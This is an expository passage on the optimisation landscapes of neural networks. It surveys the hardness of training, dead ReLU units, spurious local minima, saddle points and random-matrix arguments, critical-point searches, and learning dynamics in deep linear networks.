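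Blum and Rivest left open whether their result extends to smooth units such as sigmoids. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reviews later extensions to ReLU networks, including a proof that training stays NP-hard when the number of inputs is fixed. Training can also remain hard when only a partial fit is required. In 1987, J. Stephen Judd showed, for a less regular class of networks, that the problem remains NP-complete if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

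### What worst-case hardness leaves out

These theorems imply that every fast algorithm fails on some training sets, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, but they do not show that photographs or text resemble those training sets. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves an even stronger hardness result, but notes that its proof relies on an architecture chosen to be particularly difficult to train and that practice may not require the exact optimum.

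Changing the network can also make a hard problem easy. Blum and Rivest give an example in which the output node indicates whether the two hidden nodes have different outputs. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold node can classify any data the original network can if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming finds the node's weights in polynomial time.

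Poor local minima need not be the reason when gradient descent fails on a hard problem. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove this for tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. These networks pass their inputs up a tree, and each node combines its incoming signals with a function that is linear in each signal separately, such as multiplication. They can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Parity is a standard hard case for gradient descent because, when the relevant inputs are an unknown subset, no method that relies only on average gradients can learn every such function in a polynomial number of steps.

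Furman and colleagues nevertheless show that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest sum of squares among all settings that compute the same function. If the starting weights meet this smallest-sum condition, gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it. From any non-optimal setting that doesn't meet the condition, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

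They suggest that the difficulty comes from degenerate saddles instead. For parity on n inputs, the point where every weight is 1/2 is a saddle. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most a constant times rⁿᐟ²⁺¹. With 32 inputs, halving the distance divides this bound by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, so the surface around the saddle is very flat. The result shows that computational hardness does not, in general, require poor local minima, but it does not carry over to ReLU networks, whose loss surfaces do contain them.

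### A ReLU unit that stops learning

The simplest example needs only one ReLU unit. Let the network multiply its input by u, apply the ReLU and multiply the result by v. If the single training example has input 1 and desired output 1, half the squared error is

L(u, v) = (1 − v · max(0, u))²/2

When u is negative, the unit outputs zero whatever the value of v. The loss is therefore 1/2 throughout this region, and its derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero. Every point in the region is a local minimum, although u = v = 1 gives a loss of 0.

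Gradient descent can jump into this region. At u = v = 2, the output is 4 and both derivatives are 6. A step size of 0.5 takes both weights to −1, where the run stops permanently. A step size of 0.1 from the same start leads to the global minimum. A step size of 0.5 would be safe close to u = v = 1, but it is too large at the starting point, where the loss is steeper.

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays inactive. If three of ten hidden units are inactive on every example by a clear margin, the other seven can still learn, but small changes to the three units' weights have no effect, so the loss nearby is that of a seven-unit network. The best seven-unit fit is therefore a local minimum of the ten-unit network's loss, and a poor one if the other three units could have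 lowered the loss substantially.

Some inactive units can become active again. A unit in a later layer can do so when the layers below it change its inputs, and momentum from earlier updates can still move the weights of a unit that has just become inactive. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ReLU units are often inactive in individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

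Units in the first layer are more vulnerable because their inputs are fixed. If such a unit starts out inactive on all possible inputs, its gradient is zero at every step. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) uses this fact to prove that, under suitable assumptions, Adam and SGD with high probability miss the global minimum of a network with one hidden layer. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) extends the approach to deep ReLU networks. If each unit had a 1% chance of starting inactive, a layer of 500 would have a 99% chance of containing at least one inactive unit. But it would contain only five on average, and losing them may barely raise the loss. So a run can miss the global minimum without ending at a poor local minimum.

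### Poor minima for almost any data

Poor local minima also exist where every unit is active. Suppose the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The two ReLU units that computed the absolute value of x in the previous section fit these data exactly. If each unit instead has an incoming weight of 0, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1/3, the network outputs 2/3 for every input.

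Both units are now active on all three examples and stay active after any small change to the weights, so the network can still compute only a straight line there. The constant 2/3 is the straight line with the smallest squared error on these data, so no small change can lower the loss. These weights are therefore a local minimum, where the loss (half the average squared error) is 1/9, while the global minimum is 0.

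Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, prove that the same construction works in general for networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two units, trained with squared error on distinct inputs. If no linear model fits the data exactly, the loss has infinitely many local minima that do only as well as the best linear model. To show that these minima are not global, they point two units in opposite directions so that their kinks fall between data points. The network can then shift its predictions on the two sides of the kinks in opposite directions, and a small shift of the right sign lowers the loss.

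These minima also occur with any other unit that has two different slopes for positive and negative inputs, provided that the first is positive and the second is not negative. Leaky ReLUs have a small positive slope for negative inputs, so they cannot die as ReLUs can, but networks built from them still have these minima. So do networks whose units have slopes 1.001 and 1 and are almost linear, but deep linear networks have none. For smooth units such as sigmoid and tanh, Yun and colleagues give a three-point dataset that a network with two hidden units can fit exactly, but on which the loss also has a local minimum where the network predicts 1/3 for every point.

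The theorem applies to most real datasets with a single output, but training does not usually start at the kind of minima it constructs. With typical random starting weights, most ReLU units are active on some examples and inactive on others, so the network's function already bends between data points.

### How often gradient descent found them in small networks

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent reaches poor minima when the lowest possible loss is known to be zero. They trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Each network's output was the sum of its ReLU units' outputs. The teacher had k units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the inputs followed a standard normal distribution. The loss was half the expected squared difference between the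 two networks' outputs over this distribution, so it did not depend on the size of a training set.

For each combination of k and student width up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts until the gradient was almost zero. A tiny gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby, so they certified the end points. If the gradient has length at most ε, every Hessian eigenvalue is at least λ and the third derivatives are at most B, then moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

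−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

When ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance t. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. They computed the bounds with exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors, and checked that the minimum's loss could not be zero. Every certified end point was within two millionths of such a minimum.

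The share of runs that ended near a poor local minimum depended strongly on the size of both networks:

| Teacher units | Student of equal width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

For 20 teacher units and 20 student units, the share was 94%. At the minimum found with six units, five student units each nearly match a different teacher unit. Together these five also cover part of the remaining teacher unit, while the sixth student unit points away from it, and no small change can undo this arrangement.

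These results are the strongest evidence that gradient descent can converge to such minima from ordinary starting points. But the losses there are small, averaging 0.025 for six units and 0.033 for twenty. The best constant prediction has a loss of about 1.0 for six units and 3.4 for twenty, so the trapped student networks had already removed about 98% and 99% of that loss, respectively.

### Extra width does not always help

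Safran and Shamir's results suggest that a little extra width solves the problem, but a sigmoid network with one hidden layer can have poor local minima however wide it is. For any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are desired outputs that produce one. A 1995 theorem had claimed that every local minimum of such a network is global if there are at least as many hidden units as training examples. Sun and colleagues explain that the proof has a gap. It shows that, after an arbitrarily small change to the weights, a descending path always leads to a global minimum. A poor local minimum in a flat region can also satisfy this condition, because the change can move the weights to a different part of the region.

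Width provides a weaker guarantee. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and the inputs differ from one another in at least one coordinate, the loss has no bad basin, meaning a bounded set of points where the loss is lower than at all points immediately around it but which contains no global minimum. Any remaining poor minima must lie in flat regions that can be left without increasing the loss.

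The one-unit ReLU network shows how little this may help. It meets the condition, with one hidden unit and one example. From u = v = −1, raising v to 1 leaves the loss unchanged, and then raising u brings the loss down to zero. Gradient descent never takes this path because the gradient on the flat region is zero. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in networks whose units raise a weighted sum to a fixed power. These networks can have bad minima even when they are very wide, and some of those minima attract gradient descent from a region of positive volume, so a random start has a real chance of leading to one.

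*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that poor local minima remain in one teacher-student problem however wide the student is. The teacher has two inputs and three ReLU units, with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Unlike Safran and Shamir's students, the students here also have trainable outgoing weights. For every student width of three or more, the loss has a poor local minimum at which all the outgoing weights are positive.

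They first locate a strict minimum for a student with three units, using a computer-assisted argument like Safran and Shamir's. They then widen the student by splitting one unit into several that point in the same direction and share its weight. The outputs stay the same, but the copies can now turn independently, which could make it possible to lower the loss. Turning two equal copies by a small angle δ in opposite directions changes the loss in proportion to δ², and the sign depends on which unit was split. For one of the three units the sign is positive, so turning its copies apart raises the loss. Splitting that unit therefore leaves the wider student at a local minimum, though no longer a strict one, because shifting weight between the copies doesn't change the loss.

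A skip connection removes these minima. Here it is a learned linear path from the input straight to the output, alongside the ReLU units. The reason it helps is that a ReLU is half an absolute value plus a linear part:

max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2

Without the skip, turning a unit to improve the absolute-value part of the fit also disturbs the linear part, and the added loss can stop the unit from turning. The skip lets the linear path compensate for this. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with the skip, every local minimum with non-negative outgoing weights has zero loss. Their proof requires the student to be at least as wide as the teacher, and the teacher's units to have positive outgoing weights and directions in a single plane. They conjecture that the single-plane condition is unnecessary. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and one hidden layer, so it does not explain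 why skip connections help in deep networks, where they usually bypass individual layers.

### From existence to ordinary training

None of the existence theorems shows that ordinary training ends at a poor local minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their results describe the loss surface and do not imply that any particular algorithm converges. A poor minimum affects training only if runs from commonly used starting weights reach it, and the harm depends on how far its loss is above the lowest possible loss.

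Safran and Shamir could check both because their networks had at most 400 weights and the lowest loss was zero by design. Certifying a single end point still took them from under a minute to a few hours. Their method requires a lower bound on every eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix with a billion rows for a network with a billion weights. When a large network stops improving, researchers therefore have to rely on less direct evidence about whether it has reached a local minimum.

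## The argument from high dimension that saddle points are the obstacle

The second explanation of slow training is based on probability. A critical point is a minimum only if the surface does not bend downwards in any direction, and a large network has millions of directions or more. If the sign of each curvature were random, minima would be extremely rare among critical points, and nearly all the others would be saddles. Dauphin and colleagues used results from physics to argue that the critical points of neural networks follow roughly this pattern.

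### Coin tosses and repelling eigenvalues

Suppose a function of N variables has a critical point where each of the Hessian's N eigenvalues is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The critical point is then a minimum with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is 1/2 for one variable, about 1 in 1,000 for ten and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. In one dimension, a saddle would need a second derivative of exactly zero, which has probability zero, so intuition from graphs of one-variable functions is a poor guide to large networks.

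The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, however. Take a symmetric matrix with two rows whose entries are random normal numbers with mean zero. Its eigenvalues are

m ± √(d² + b²)

where m is the average of the two diagonal entries, d is half their difference and b is the off-diagonal entry. In the standard model, diagonal entries have twice the variance of off-diagonal ones, which makes m, d and b independent with equal variance. Both eigenvalues are then positive with probability (2 − √2)/4, or 14.6%, compared with 25% for two coin tosses.

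The probability is lower because the eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart. They coincide only if d and b are both zero, and two such conditions are rarely met together. In a larger matrix, every pair of eigenvalues repels in this way, and the probability density contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for each pair. Physicists picture the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line, which repel each other while a spring-like force pulls them towards zero. Forcing all the charges onto the positive half of the line squeezes them together. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability falls exponentially in N², whereas N coin tosses contribute only N factors of 1/2.

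In 2006, Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated the exact rate. For large N, the probability that all the eigenvalues are positive falls roughly as

exp(−N² (ln 3)/4) ≈ exp(−0.275N²)

For a hundred variables, this is a decimal point followed by more than a thousand zeros.

### How loss and index are linked in a random function

Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, counted the critical points of Gaussian random functions, whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. In their model, the correlation between the values at two points depends only on the distance between the points. The Hessian at a critical point is then a random matrix like those above, plus a single random number z added to every diagonal entry. Adding z shifts all the eigenvalues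 by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so repulsion does not make this shift less likely.

This makes minima far more common than the random-matrix estimate implies. For large N, the eigenvalues of the random matrix fill the range from −2s to 2s in a semicircular distribution, where s sets the scale. The shift z has a standard deviation of s/√N. Making every eigenvalue positive takes a shift of about 2s, or 2√N standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly e⁻²ᴺ. Among critical points, the proportion is higher by a factor of about eᴺ, because strong curvature makes the gradient take a wider range of values near each point and so reach zero more often. Minima therefore make up about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points, or 1 in 10⁴³ for a hundred variables, which is still rarer than the coin-toss estimate.

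*On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) is an earlier version of Dauphin and colleagues' argument. It gives e⁻ᴺ as the rate at which unconstrained random matrices have only positive eigenvalues. This greatly understates how rare such matrices are, although it happens to be the right rate for Bray and Dean's critical points.

The shift also depends on the loss. At points where the random function is low, z tends to be positive, so fewer eigenvalues are negative. Let the average loss be zero, and let E be the negative level below which nearly all critical points are minima. Bray and Dean's formulas then give the typical index α at loss ε as

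α = (arccos x − x√(1 − x²))/π, with x = ε/E

| Loss | Typical index |
|---|---|
| E (low) | 0 |
| 0.9E | 0.02 |
| 0.5E | 0.20 |
| 0 (average) | 0.50 |
| −0.5E | 0.80 |
| −E (high) | 1 |

The share of critical points lying a fixed distance off this curve shrinks exponentially with N. At average loss the semicircle is centred on zero, where it is highest, so many directions are nearly flat. A typical critical point at a middling loss therefore has many descent directions, but the loss falls very slowly along a lot of them, which is how the argument accounts for plateaus.

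Dauphin and colleagues infer that all local minima probably have a loss very close to that of the global minimum. That does not follow for every random function. In Bray and Dean's model, the typical loss of a minimum does not depend on the size of the region, but the lowest loss keeps falling as the region grows, so the gap between them can become large. Whether index and loss are linked also depends on the size of the region. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, prove that there are three regimes, depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the dimension, and that critical points form layers by index in only one of them.

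### How gradient descent and Newton's method move near a saddle

Even if saddles are everywhere, they matter only if they hold training up. Close to a critical point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the loss is approximately

L = L* + ½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λₙvₙ²)

where L* is the loss at the critical point and vᵢ is the displacement from it along the i-th eigenvector. The slope in that direction is λᵢvᵢ, so a gradient step changes vᵢ to (1 − ηλᵢ)vᵢ. If λᵢ is negative, the displacement grows by a factor of 1 + η|λᵢ| per step. Gradient descent therefore moves away from a saddle, but the speed depends on how strong the negative curvature is.

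The largest curvature limits that speed, because η has to stay below 2 divided by it. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 100, the only negative one is −0.01, and η is 0.01. The displacement along the direction of negative curvature grows by 0.01% per step, so it takes about 69,000 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1. If the negative eigenvalue were −1, it would take about 700.

Newton's method removes this dependence on curvature. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which divides the slope along each eigenvector by λᵢ:

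Δw = −H⁻¹∇L

The step along each eigenvector is then −vᵢ, which leads straight to the critical point. Near a minimum, this is ideal. Near a saddle, dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the step, so Newton's method climbs back towards the saddle in the directions where it should descend away from it.

The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue that is large enough to make them all positive. If the most negative eigenvalue is −1, the constant has to exceed 1. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, each step then moves less than 1% as far as an undamped Newton step would, so Newton's method loses much of its advantage.

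Saddle-free Newton, the method that Dauphin and colleagues propose, divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue instead:

Δw = −|H|⁻¹∇L

Here |H| has the same eigenvectors as H, but all its eigenvalues are positive. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | New displacement if λ > 0 | New displacement if λ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1 − ηλ)v | (1 + η\|λ\|)v |
| Newton | 0 | 0 |
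| Saddle-free Newton | 0 | 2v |

Saddle-free Newton doubles the displacement along every downward direction, however gentle. In the example above, it needs ten steps where gradient descent needs 69,000.

Using absolute eigenvalues was not new, but Dauphin and colleagues gave a reason for it that also applies far from critical points. They choose the step that most reduces the linear approximation of the loss, while limiting how much the linear and quadratic approximations differ. The difference is ½|ΔwᵀHΔw|, which never exceeds ½Δwᵀ|H|Δw. Limiting this upper bound instead gives the saddle-free step.

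*Don't Be So Positive* (2024) proposes another remedy, which is to take a negative step size whenever a second-order direction points uphill. This reverses the whole step, whereas saddle-free Newton reverses only the parts along negative curvature.

### Searching small networks for critical points

Newton's method moves toward critical points of every kind, so it can also be used to find them. Dauphin and colleagues used it to test whether index rises with loss in real networks. They shrank images from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) to 10 by 10 pixels so that they could compute the full Hessian.

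For MNIST, they ran 200 Newton searches on a small network. Half started from weights taken from 20 earlier training runs after up to 20 passes through the data, with a little random noise added. The other half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 three-layer networks with SGD for 10 to 300 passes and started the searches from the resulting weights.

On both datasets, the critical points that Dauphin and colleagues found lay close to a curve on which the index rises with the loss. The distribution of eigenvalues shifted towards negative values as the loss rose, though it was not a semicircle. It also had a large peak at zero, which they took as a sign of plateaus around the critical points. They concluded that the theory of random functions holds qualitatively for neural networks.

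They then compared optimisers on the same shrunken images. With the smallest networks, SGD, damped Newton and saddle-free Newton reached similar training errors. As the networks grew, saddle-free Newton reached much lower training errors than the other two, as one would expect if larger networks have more saddles for those methods to get stuck near.

Full Hessians are out of reach for larger networks, so there they applied the method within a small set of directions chosen to capture the strongest curvatures. They tested it on two harder problems:

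- The first was a deep autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers and full-size MNIST images. SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Saddle-free Newton, using 500 directions, took over from there and reached 0.57. The best earlier result was 0.69, from a second-order method called Hessian-free optimisation.
- The second was a recurrent network with 120 hidden units, which learned to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. After SGD had stalled, saddle-free Newton lowered the error sharply and ended at a point with fewer negative eigenvalues. Continuing with a damped Newton method instead brought little improvement.

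These improvements in optimisation suggest that the SGD runs had stopped well above the lowest loss the networks could reach. The evidence that saddle points stopped them is weaker. For the recurrent network, Dauphin and colleagues say only that SGD was "possibly" near a saddle point.

### Neural networks as spin glasses

The searches suggested that networks resemble random functions but did not explain why. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the resemblance from the structure of a ReLU network. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. An active path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along the way, and a path through an inactive unit contributes nothing.

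With enough simplifying assumptions, this sum turns into the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model that physicists devised for magnets with irregularly aligned spins. For three layers of weights, the loss becomes

L(w) = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ, with w₁² + w₂² + … = Λ

where Λ is the number of distinct weights, the sum runs over all triples of weights, and the coefficients X are independent normal numbers. Mathematicians had already worked out where the critical points of this function lie when Λ is large. Nearly all critical points with only a few negative eigenvalues fall in a narrow band just above the global minimum. For three layers, the formulas put the band between about −1.657Λ and −1.633Λ, so a typical local minimum is within about 1.5% of the lowest value, measured from the average of zero. The band has layers of its own. Its lowest part contains only minima, the next part also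 contains saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and so on. Critical points above the band are almost certainly saddles with many ways down.

This is a stronger result than the Gaussian argument provides, since it says how close the minima are to the global one. But it depends on assumptions that real networks violate:

- **Independent inputs.** The model gives every path its own random input. With 100 pixels and 25 hidden units there are 2,500 paths, and each pixel feeds 25 of them.
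- **Independent activity.** Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. In a real ReLU network, the input and the weights decide which paths are active.
- **Interchangeable weights.** A small number of distinct weights is spread almost evenly over the network, and the sum of their squares is fixed.

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether others could drop some of them. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the assumptions remove both the desired outputs and the non-linear function from the loss. Under the model, a network therefore has the same loss surface whether its training labels are right or scrambled.

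Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions but kept the one about independent activity, and proved that every local minimum is then global. But real ReLU networks provably have poor local minima on almost any realistic data. Under the assumption, the on-off switching of the units averages to a constant factor, which leaves a linear network without the switching that creates those minima.

There is some evidence that a banded structure can survive when the loss depends on data. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) counts critical points in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign or phase. The critical points again concentrate in a well-defined band of loss, and at these points the model's outputs are clearly related to the true ones. But phase retrieval is much simpler than training a deep network.

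### A thousand networks of each size

Choromanska and colleagues also looked for the band experimentally. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, with a single hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units, on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Each network started from different random weights and made 200 passes through the data. For comparison, they ran SGD from 1,000 random starts on simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 dimensions.

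In both cases, the final losses varied less from run to run as size increased, even after rescaling to make the averages comparable. Distinctly poor final values occurred sometimes in small systems but rarely in large ones. In networks with up to 100 hidden units, about 1% or less of the eigenvalues at the end points were negative, after tiny ones were counted as zero. SGD also did at least as well as simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients and so should not stall at saddles. So SGD did not seem to get stuck at saddles with many downward directions in these small networks.

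The narrowing agrees with the spin-glass prediction but does not test it directly, because the published distributions show test losses, while the theory concerns the training loss. The correlation between the two losses fell as the networks grew, from 0.76 at 25 hidden units to 0.41 at 500. Wider networks might also give more consistent results because they average over more units, however their critical points are arranged.

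### Searches that stop where the gradient is not zero

The direct evidence for the loss-index curve depends on Newton searches actually finding critical points, but *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) showed that they often do not.

Practical searches for critical points minimize the squared length of the gradient. The gradient of half this squared length is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of the loss L. It is zero at every critical point, but also wherever the Hessian maps a non-zero gradient to zero. Frye and colleagues call points of the second kind strictly gradient-flat. The loss still has a slope there, but to second order it changes linearly along the gradient, so the curvature can't be used to decide how far to move in that direction.

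One of their examples, restricted to a single variable, is

f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40

The function's only critical point is the minimum at x = −3. At x = √2 the second derivative is zero but the slope is about 3.3. The size of the slope has a local minimum there, so a search that minimizes it can settle at that point if it starts nearby. The run would appear to have converged on a plot of the gradient, because the scale also has to fit the much larger starting value.

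To see how much this matters, Frye and colleagues first tested a linear network, for which theory gives the exact critical points. Searches that ran until the gradient was extremely small reproduced the correct relation between loss and index. When they stopped the searches earlier, the relation came out badly wrong. They then turned to a non-linear autoencoder with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and ran 100 searches of up to 500 steps:

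| Where the search ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Probably at a critical point | 14% |
| In a gradient-flat region with a larger gradient | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

Nearly all the searches passed through gradient-flat regions. When Frye and colleagues took the flattest point from each search and plotted loss against index, they got the same kind of curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, in which the index rose with the loss and there were no minima at high loss. Most of these points were not critical points, and the few that probably were did not follow the curve. Those few had the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero, and a low but non-zero index. In another test, on 50 images with random labels, a search found a poor local minimum.

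Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be before they accepted a point as critical, so nobody can tell how many of their points were critical. Frye and colleagues lacked the details to replicate the searches exactly, and the networks they used were very small. They conclude that the numerical evidence is in doubt, not that the theory is false. The curve does seem to show that negative curvature is more common at high loss, but this can be true of points where training would keep moving.

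The same caution applies to Sankar and Balasubramanian's *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?* (2017), which argues that successful networks converge to saddles. One of their MNIST networks classified about 96% of the digits correctly, yet 2,383 of the 19,885 eigenvalues of its Hessian were negative. But they stopped training when the error had almost stopped changing and did not check that the gradient was zero, so the directions of negative curvature do not establish that the network was at a saddle.

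### Escaping a plateau without a saddle

That leaves the success of saddle-free Newton as evidence that saddles had held SGD back. A simple bowl shows why this inference is unsafe. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = (100x² + 0.01y²)/2

This function is convex, so it has no saddle points. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 69,000 steps to bring y from 1 to 0.001, the same number it needed to escape the saddle in the earlier example. Saddle-free Newton reaches the minimum in one step. If training switched from gradient descent to saddle-free Newton, the loss curve would show a long plateau that ends at the switch. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues themselves note that a wide spread of eigenvalues can make some directions look flat.

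The damped Newton run on the recurrent network made little progress, even though the method also rescales directions of positive curvature. This does not show that saddle points were the obstacle, because damping strong enough to cancel the negative eigenvalues also shortens the steps along shallow directions of positive curvature. Those shorter steps could also explain the lack of progress.

Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, measured how much the loss could be lowered along directions of positive and negative curvature. They trained a convolutional network with 3.3 million weights on MNIST, computed the Hessian's largest positive and most negative eigenvalues at various stages, and searched along each corresponding eigenvector for the step that lowered the loss the most. Along directions of positive curvature, the best step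 size was close to 1/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, as Newton's method prescribes. Along directions of negative curvature, the best step size had no clear relation to λ, so dividing by |λ| is not ideal there.

The largest decreases in loss along any individual direction were along directions of negative curvature. These decreases stayed available throughout training, which suggests that ordinary optimisers use them poorly. But there were far more directions of positive curvature, and together they offered a larger decrease. An optimiser that rescales both kinds could therefore get most of its advantage from the positive ones. The measurements cover one small network and less than 0.01% of its eigenvalues, so the balance may differ elsewhere.

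To show that a saddle caused a plateau, one would have to show that the gradient nearly vanishes there and that training escapes along a direction of negative curvature. Frye and colleagues note that in the autoencoder experiment, saddle-free Newton appears to have ended with a gradient length of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training, so even its final point was probably not a critical point. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues examined the paths of ordinary training runs and found little sign that saddles had slowed them. Saddles that arise from a network's structure, such as the one at zero weights, are a separate matter because their existence does not depend on a comparison with random functions.

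## Saddle points caused by symmetry and small starting weights

Some saddle points come from a network's structure, regardless of its training data. The simplest is the point where every weight is zero. If a network has at least two layers of weights, no biases, and units that return zero for a zero input, changing any one weight from zero leaves the output at zero, because every path from input to output still passes through another zero weight. Duplicating a hidden unit creates more critical points. For several kinds of network, researchers have worked out how long training stays near these points.

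### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network generalizes the two-weight network by multiplying its input by several weight matrices in turn. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that, with two weight matrices and squared error, every local minimum is global. Their proof covered hidden layers narrower than the input and output, and they conjectured that the result also holds for deeper networks.

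Kawaguchi proved the conjecture in 2016 for any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. Every critical point that is not a global minimum is then a saddle. These saddles are all strict in networks with two weight matrices, but some are degenerate in networks with three or more.

Kawaguchi also narrowed down where degenerate saddles can be. If the product of all the weight matrices except the first and the last has the highest rank that the hidden layers' widths allow, any saddle at that point is strict. This condition doesn't hold at the origin, where the product is zero. Deep linear networks therefore have no poor local minima, but they do have very flat places that could slow gradient descent a lot. Kawaguchi left open how to deal with degenerate saddles efficiently.

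### Learning one feature at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the whole course of training for a linear network with two weight matrices in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), which builds on their *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013). They assumed small random starting weights, a very small step size and uncorrelated inputs.

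Under these assumptions, training depends only on the correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into separate modes. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. If a is the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, then

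τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. The factor a makes growth very slow at first. The mode then rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at s. Starting from a small value a₀, this takes a time of about

(τ/s) ln(s/a₀)

so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. A network with a single weight matrix has no such factor. Its equation is τ db/dt = s − b, and it learns all modes at about the same time, without a plateau.

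Saxe and colleagues illustrate the order of learning with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version of their example, suppose that all four items can grow, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The modes are then:

| Mode | Relative strength | Prediction for "salmon can fly" once learned |
|---|---|---|
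| What all four items share | 2.65 | 0.25 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 0.5 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 0 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 0 |

The network learns the broad distinction before the finer ones. Partway through training, it half predicts that salmon can fly, an error absent from the data, because it has learned that salmon are animals but not yet how they differ from canaries. Saxe and colleagues prove that the single-matrix network never goes through such a stage. Non-linear networks in earlier simulations also separated animals from plants before they separated birds from fish.

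Saddles cause the plateaus between these steps. When some modes are complete and the others are still close to zero, da/dt is almost zero for all of them. The network is then near a critical point, and the loss falls further only as the missing modes grow. This is the direct evidence that the saddle-free Newton experiments lacked, although it concerns a much simpler network.

### Depth and the time to escape

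The effect of depth is easiest to see in a chain of L single weights that all have the same value u. The loss is (1 − uᴸ)²/2, where the superscript is a power. With infinitely small steps, each weight changes at the rate

du/dt = uᴸ⁻¹(1 − uᴸ)

The first factor is the product of the other weights in the chain. While u is small, the bracket is close to 1. Leaving it out gives a rough estimate of the time that u needs to grow to 1:

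| Weights in the chain | Early growth du/dt | Time from 0.5 | Time from 0.01 | Time from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | u | 0.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | u² | 1 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | u³ | 1.5 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With two weights, growth is exponential, so the time is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. With three, it is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. At a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 46 steps with two weights, 1,000 with three and 50,000 with four. Starting ten times closer to zero adds only 2.3 time units for two weights, but it multiplies the time by ten for three and by a hundred for four. When the weights start at 0.5, depth makes little difference.

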